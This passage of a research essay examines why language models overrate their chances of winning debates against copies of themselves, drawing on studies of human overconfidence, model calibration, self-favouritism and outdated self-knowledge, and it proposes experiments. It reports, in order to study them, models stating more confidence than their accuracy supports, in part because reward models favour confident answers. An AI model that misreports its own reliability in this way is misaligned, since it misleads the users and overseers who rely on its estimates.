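In another experiment, 46 students imagined that their scores so far were in the middle of a large class, then predicted the percentile at which they would finish. The average prediction was 61 if the professor cancelled the review sessions, 68 if nothing changed and 71 if the professor dropped some material and added review time, though the difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Even with the review sessions cancelled, students expected to finish well above the middle, so neglecting rivals was not their only error.

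Kruger and colleagues (2008) note that wild cards also make poker players overconfident about winning, even though the cards help every player. Competitors become underconfident when they all face the same difficulty.

Windschitl and colleagues identify two causes. One is egocentrism, meaning that people know more about themselves than about their opponents and think of themselves more readily. The other is focalism, meaning that people look for reasons why whichever competitor the question names would win. Both could raise a model's forecast of its own chances, but only focalism would also make it overrate its opponent if the question named the opponent instead.

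Models debating each other showed some sign of neglecting their opponent. Their opening forecasts were about the same whether the instructions called an identical opponent highly skilled or equally competent, although both descriptions may have lowered the forecasts.

A debater has seen only its own speech when it places its first bet, so it can reasonably rely on that speech. But a model that rates its opening as strong should take into account that it usually writes strong openings, and that a copy of it does too.

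Repeated play might teach a player to consider its rival. *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions* (Rose and Windschitl, 2008) reports four experiments with contests of several rounds, in which feedback reduced the bias, but only under restrictive conditions. The models in the debates got no feedback on how their earlier debates had ended.

### Why hard contests should reverse the lean

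Don Moore and Paul Healy (2008), in *The Trouble with Overconfidence*, distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation means thinking one's performance was better than it was. Overplacement means wrongly ranking oneself above others. Overprecision means being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Coding agents that expect to solve more tasks than they do are overestimating their performance, and a model that expects to beat its own copy is overplacing itself.

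In Moore and Healy's account, players know little about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose players expect to solve half the problems in a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone solves 20%. A player who has struggled might lower their estimate of their own score to 30% but of their rival's only to 40%, because they haven't seen the rival struggle. They overestimate their own score by 10 points but expect to lose. If the quiz is easy and everyone solves 80%, the same reasoning might lead the player to estimate 70% for themselves and 60% for their rival. They then underestimate their own score but expect to win.

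Players can make these errors without being irrational. Let a player's score be *d* + *s*, where *d* is how easy the contest is for everyone and *s* is how well that player does relative to the average. Suppose that *d* and each player's *s* are independent and follow the standard bell curve. A player sees its own score *x* but can't tell how much of it comes from *d*. On average half of it does, so the player should expect its rival to score *x*/2. Its correct forecast of winning works out at

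Φ(0.41*x*),

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. In contests one standard deviation easier than usual, both players' forecasts average 65%. In contests that much harder than usual, they average 35%. Over all contests they average 50%, and the players are perfectly calibrated.

Even rational players can therefore fail the sum test if an experimenter picks only contests that are unusually easy for everyone, because the players expected a wider range of difficulty. The policy debates could be such a selection, since language models write persuasive speeches easily.

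That is a weak justification for forecasts above 50% in the self-matches, though. The models were told that their opponent was equally competent, and a model's own fluency should not be new information to it. If its forecast already accounts for how easily it produces speeches, *d* is no longer hidden, and the correct average returns to 50%.

The account makes the risky prediction that models should give themselves less than an even chance against an equal opponent when the task is hard. Models' overconfidence on hard exam questions is overestimation, so it doesn't contradict this. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the prediction with win forecasts. Moore has a study under way that comes close. According to the Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, people and models guessed how others had answered survey questions,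 then estimated their own and others' performance. The platform collected forecasts of the results until 30 November 2026, and the results do not yet seem to be public.

### Training that rewards confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it to give answers that people like. In a common version of this later training, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. Developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. If the reward model gives confident answers higher scores whether or not they are right, the language model will learn to express more confidence than its accuracy justifies.

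Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often have this preference, as Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) note in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared the base and fully trained versions of six open models on multiple-choice exam questions, measuring calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often its answers were right.

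Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured models' confidence from the probabilities they assigned internally to the four answer options. The average calibration error was 6 percentage points for the base models and 22 for the trained models in a normal chat format. When the researchers instead asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, the error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the trained ones.

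Later training on human approval does harm, but it can't easily explain the whole error, because the base models were already bad at stating percentages, and a win forecast is a stated percentage. Base models may have picked up the problem from human writing, in which people often sound surer than they should, or they may have misunderstood the request because they haven't been trained to follow instructions.

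It also can't explain cases in which trained models claim to know less than they do. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, share prices and central bank decisions. In the controlled comparison, GPT-5 gave the right answer for 76% of the facts but claimed to know only 38%. It was right about 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, compared with about 27% expected by chance. If these figures all cover the same questions, GPT-5 must have been right about nearly everything it claimed to know, so its claims still helped predict which answers were right.

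Training may teach models to be cautious about dated facts and confident in their own arguments, but the general claim that training rewards confidence doesn't predict this difference. Researchers would need to specify which kinds of confidence training rewards, and then test that explanation.

Training a model to give accurate confidence can also teach it to use the wrong signal. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. The models' confidence followed their accuracy on questions like those in training, but on other subjects it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one answer over the others. On those subjects, a model that would give the same wrong answer every time would be very confident in it.

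Yax and colleagues studied factual questions, and nobody seems to have measured consistency and win forecasts together. Their finding might also apply to debates. A model told to argue for a carbon market will probably produce much the same case each time, and so will a copy told to argue against it. If confidence follows consistency here too, both will be confident.

### A habit of naming high numbers

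Some forecasts look habitual, such as DeepSeek Chat's run of bets at about 70 under one set of instructions, or the tight cluster of opening forecasts around 73% in debates between different models. If models tend to give a figure of about 70% when asked for a probability, two copies of a model will both give that figure, whatever their chances.

However, the average forecasts in the debates ranged from 50% to 83%, depending on the instructions, the opponent and the round, whereas a fixed habit should produce the same forecast every time.

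The evidence better supports a looser version of the idea, that models may overrate whichever possibility the question mentions. This is close to what Windschitl and colleagues call focalism. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models each of the four possible answers to a question in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. Only one answer could be correct, so the four percentages should have added up to 100%. When the conversation presented each answer as the model's own, they added up to about 315% on average, or 79% per answer. When it presented each answer as the user's, they still added up to about 243%, or 61% per answer.

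This resembles the excess in the two sides' forecasts in the debates. The average answer was 54 points above the correct 25%. It was still 36 points above when the model had no apparent stake in the answer, so about two thirds of the excess did not depend on whose answer it was. The test used relatively small open models and factual questions, and the share may well differ for contests.

### Arguing for one side

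Debaters might come to believe in their side because they have to defend it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people at international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, each debater estimated how likely their side of the motion was to win most of the other debates in that round. Leaving out the debater's own debate helps separate belief in the side from belief in one's own skill.

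People who had to argue for a motion gave its supporters a better chance of winning than people who had to argue against it did. The difference was about a quarter of a standard deviation. It was much the same after an hour of debate, and offering a prize ten times larger for accurate estimates did not significantly reduce it. It arose partly because debaters had collected more arguments for their own side and didn't allow for the imbalance.

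A language model could make this mistake even if it has no preference for winning. When told to defend a policy, it writes out reasons for the policy, and those reasons are in its context when it bets. The imbalance is greatest after the opening, when the debater has seen only its own speech. By the last bet, two of the five speeches it has seen come from the other side. If this were the main cause, the forecasts should have fallen by then, but they rose.

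People can also have a motive for being overconfident. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people a difficult test and afterwards told half of them that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those who were told this became more confident in private too, although the test was already over. Believing in one's case may also help in a debate. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side scored higher, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports a similar result for models. Training a model to win debates could therefore, in principle, also train it to believe the side it is arguing.

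But models can be overconfident without arguing for a side. Coding agents are overconfident before they have written any code, when they have nothing to defend. Arguing for a side could still add to the overconfidence in debates. Prasad and Nguyen's data can't show how much, because their debaters made their first bet after their first speech. Asking for a bet before the opening speech would help measure this, as would asking for one before the model learns which side it is on.

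### Favouring one's own work

Perhaps models favor their own writing. Kaddour and colleagues tested this by having two models review finished solutions to 25 coding tasks. Each model estimated the chance that each solution worked, whether it or the other model had written it.

| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT's solutions | Average estimate for Gemini's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 74% | 51% |
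| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |
| Actual success on the full set of 100 tasks | 35% | 22% |

Both reviewers preferred GPT's solutions, which did work more often, at least on the full set. GPT rated them 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini rated them 19 points higher than its own. Kaddour and colleagues read this as GPT favouring itself and Gemini doing the reverse, but a shared preference for GPT's solutions is a simpler explanation. Subtracting that preference and the general difference in generosity between the reviewers leaves an average favouritism of only 2 points towards a model's own solutions. Every estimate in the table is also far too high, including those for the other model's work.

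The result is the same for newer models. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed changes to machine-learning programs. These three models and two others then predicted how much each change would help or hurt, and the researchers ran the experiments to check. For 269 proposed changes, the researchers compared each model's prediction with the other models' predictions, after adjusting for that model's usual tendencies.

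The models showed almost no favouritism towards their own ideas. On average, they rated them higher than the other models did by 0.01 standard deviations of the actual results, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.08. They weren't generally optimistic either. They underestimated large changes in both directions, and their predictions for ideas that made no difference were close to zero on average. These results don't rule out optimism about winning, because the task had no opponent and the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the program worse.

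Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, however, found a strong effect of ownership. Presenting an answer as the model's own raised its stated percentage by 18 points on average in the six open models, and by 11 points in GPT-5.2. In the main experiment, the researchers chose the answers they attributed to the model, including some it would never have chosen. The effect also appeared in mathematics problems and other questions without answer options.

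These results are compatible if a model's judgement of a text depends on where the text appears in the conversation. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were fresh copies that read the solution as a document. Bansal and colleagues likewise gave each model the idea and the code to assess. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues instead placed the work among the model's own earlier turns. A model may have little ability or inclination to favour text merely because it wrote it, yet still treat its earlier turns as something it has already endorsed.

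Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind, in which the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right. But their prompts also differed in wording, since one referred to "your answer" and the other to "the answer", and this may explain part of the result.

A model's speeches in a debate are its own turns in a conversation, so this effect could raise its win forecast. It could also explain part of the rise during a debate, since each round adds another of the model's speeches. An increase of 11 to 18 points would be similar in size to the 14 points by which the models' opening forecasts against copies of themselves were too high. That comparison is loose, because nobody has shown that the effect carries over from exam answers to contests.

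### Outdated knowledge of one's own ability

A model learns about language models mainly from text written before it existed, so its picture of what it can do may be out of date. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 2026) reports a quick experiment that tested this. With no identifying information in their instructions, the latest Claude and OpenAI models knew which family they belonged to but not their version or size. They were also bad at estimating their capabilities, and recent models estimated them too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave themselves similar scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of general ability.

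The models could use the web and run code to test themselves, but this barely changed their estimates. Most of the change came from the models working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released later. Variengien suggests that although models solve many hard tasks in training, their beliefs about themselves come more from descriptions of earlier models than from experience of their own behaviour.

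Models underrate their general ability, which they wouldn't do if they were overconfident about everything, but they can still overrate their chances in a particular contest. A model may have learned from its training text that language models of a certain period made many mistakes, yet conclude that it is winning because it has just written a fluent speech. Nobody has asked the same models to estimate both their general ability and their chances in a particular contest.

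Outdated knowledge also doesn't explain the lean, because a strong new model that thinks it is an older one should expect to lose to opponents it would beat. In a self-match, a model's mistaken beliefs about its own ability should apply equally to its copy, so the errors cancel. If Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 played each other and each thought the two were equally capable, both would forecast 50%. Fable would be underconfident and Haiku overconfident, but their forecasts would still sum to 100%.

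Outdated knowledge could therefore explain why a model misjudges which opponents it can beat. However, it can explain why both sides expect to win only if models update their estimates of their own ability but not of their opponents' ability.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful addition to the debate experiment would be a forecast from a copy of the model that hadn't taken part. After each round, researchers would give a fresh copy exactly the speeches that one debater had seen, labelled A and B, and ask how likely A was to win. If the debater gave 75% and the fresh copy gave 50%, something about taking part must have raised the forecast. If both gave 75%, taking part wouldn't matter much.

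Even then, the fresh copy might give A a 75% chance either because it rates A's speeches higher or because it overrates any side that the question mentions. Asking a second fresh copy for B's chance, with the same speeches, would show which. An answer of about 25% would mean that the copies rate A's speeches higher, whereas another 75% would mean that they overrate the side mentioned.

The debaters themselves would answer two more questions. The first, which would replace the usual question for some debaters, is how likely the *opponent* is to win. The second, borrowed from Schwardmann and colleagues, is how likely the debater's side of the motion is to win most debates between other models. In self-matches, the explanations predict different answers.

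| Explanation | Fresh copy asked about A | Debater asked about its opponent's chance | Debater asked about its side in other debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrating whatever the question names | Too high | Too high | Too high |
| Thinking mostly about oneself | About right | Too low | About right |
| Having argued for one side | About right | Too low | Too high |
| Trusting one's own turns in a conversation | About right, until A's speeches appear as the copy's own turns | Too low | About right |

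"About right" means an average forecast of 50% over both sides of many debates. The third column needs both sides' answers because one side of a motion may be easier to defend.

Researchers could separate the second and fourth rows by changing where the speeches appear. They would give the fresh copy the same text again, but with A's speeches presented as the copy's own earlier turns. A rise in its forecast would show the effect of ownership alone, since the copy hasn't written anything. Giving both debaters the same handicap, such as a limit of 100 words per speech, would test for neglect of the rival, because a shared handicap gives the debaters no reason to lower their forecasts on average.

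Testing the effect of training would require comparing a base model with its trained version, and some developers release both. Researchers could show each model finished debates and ask for the chance that debater A won. Base models are poor at following instructions, so it would be better to give them an unfinished sentence to complete, such as "The probability that A won is". If the base model's forecasts for A and for B add up to about 100% and the trained model's add up to much more, the lean came from the later training.

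More than one explanation is probably true, so the size of each difference matters more than whether it exists. The fresh copy should also see the debater's private reasoning in half the trials. Otherwise the two forecasts could differ because the debater had worked out something the copy never read.
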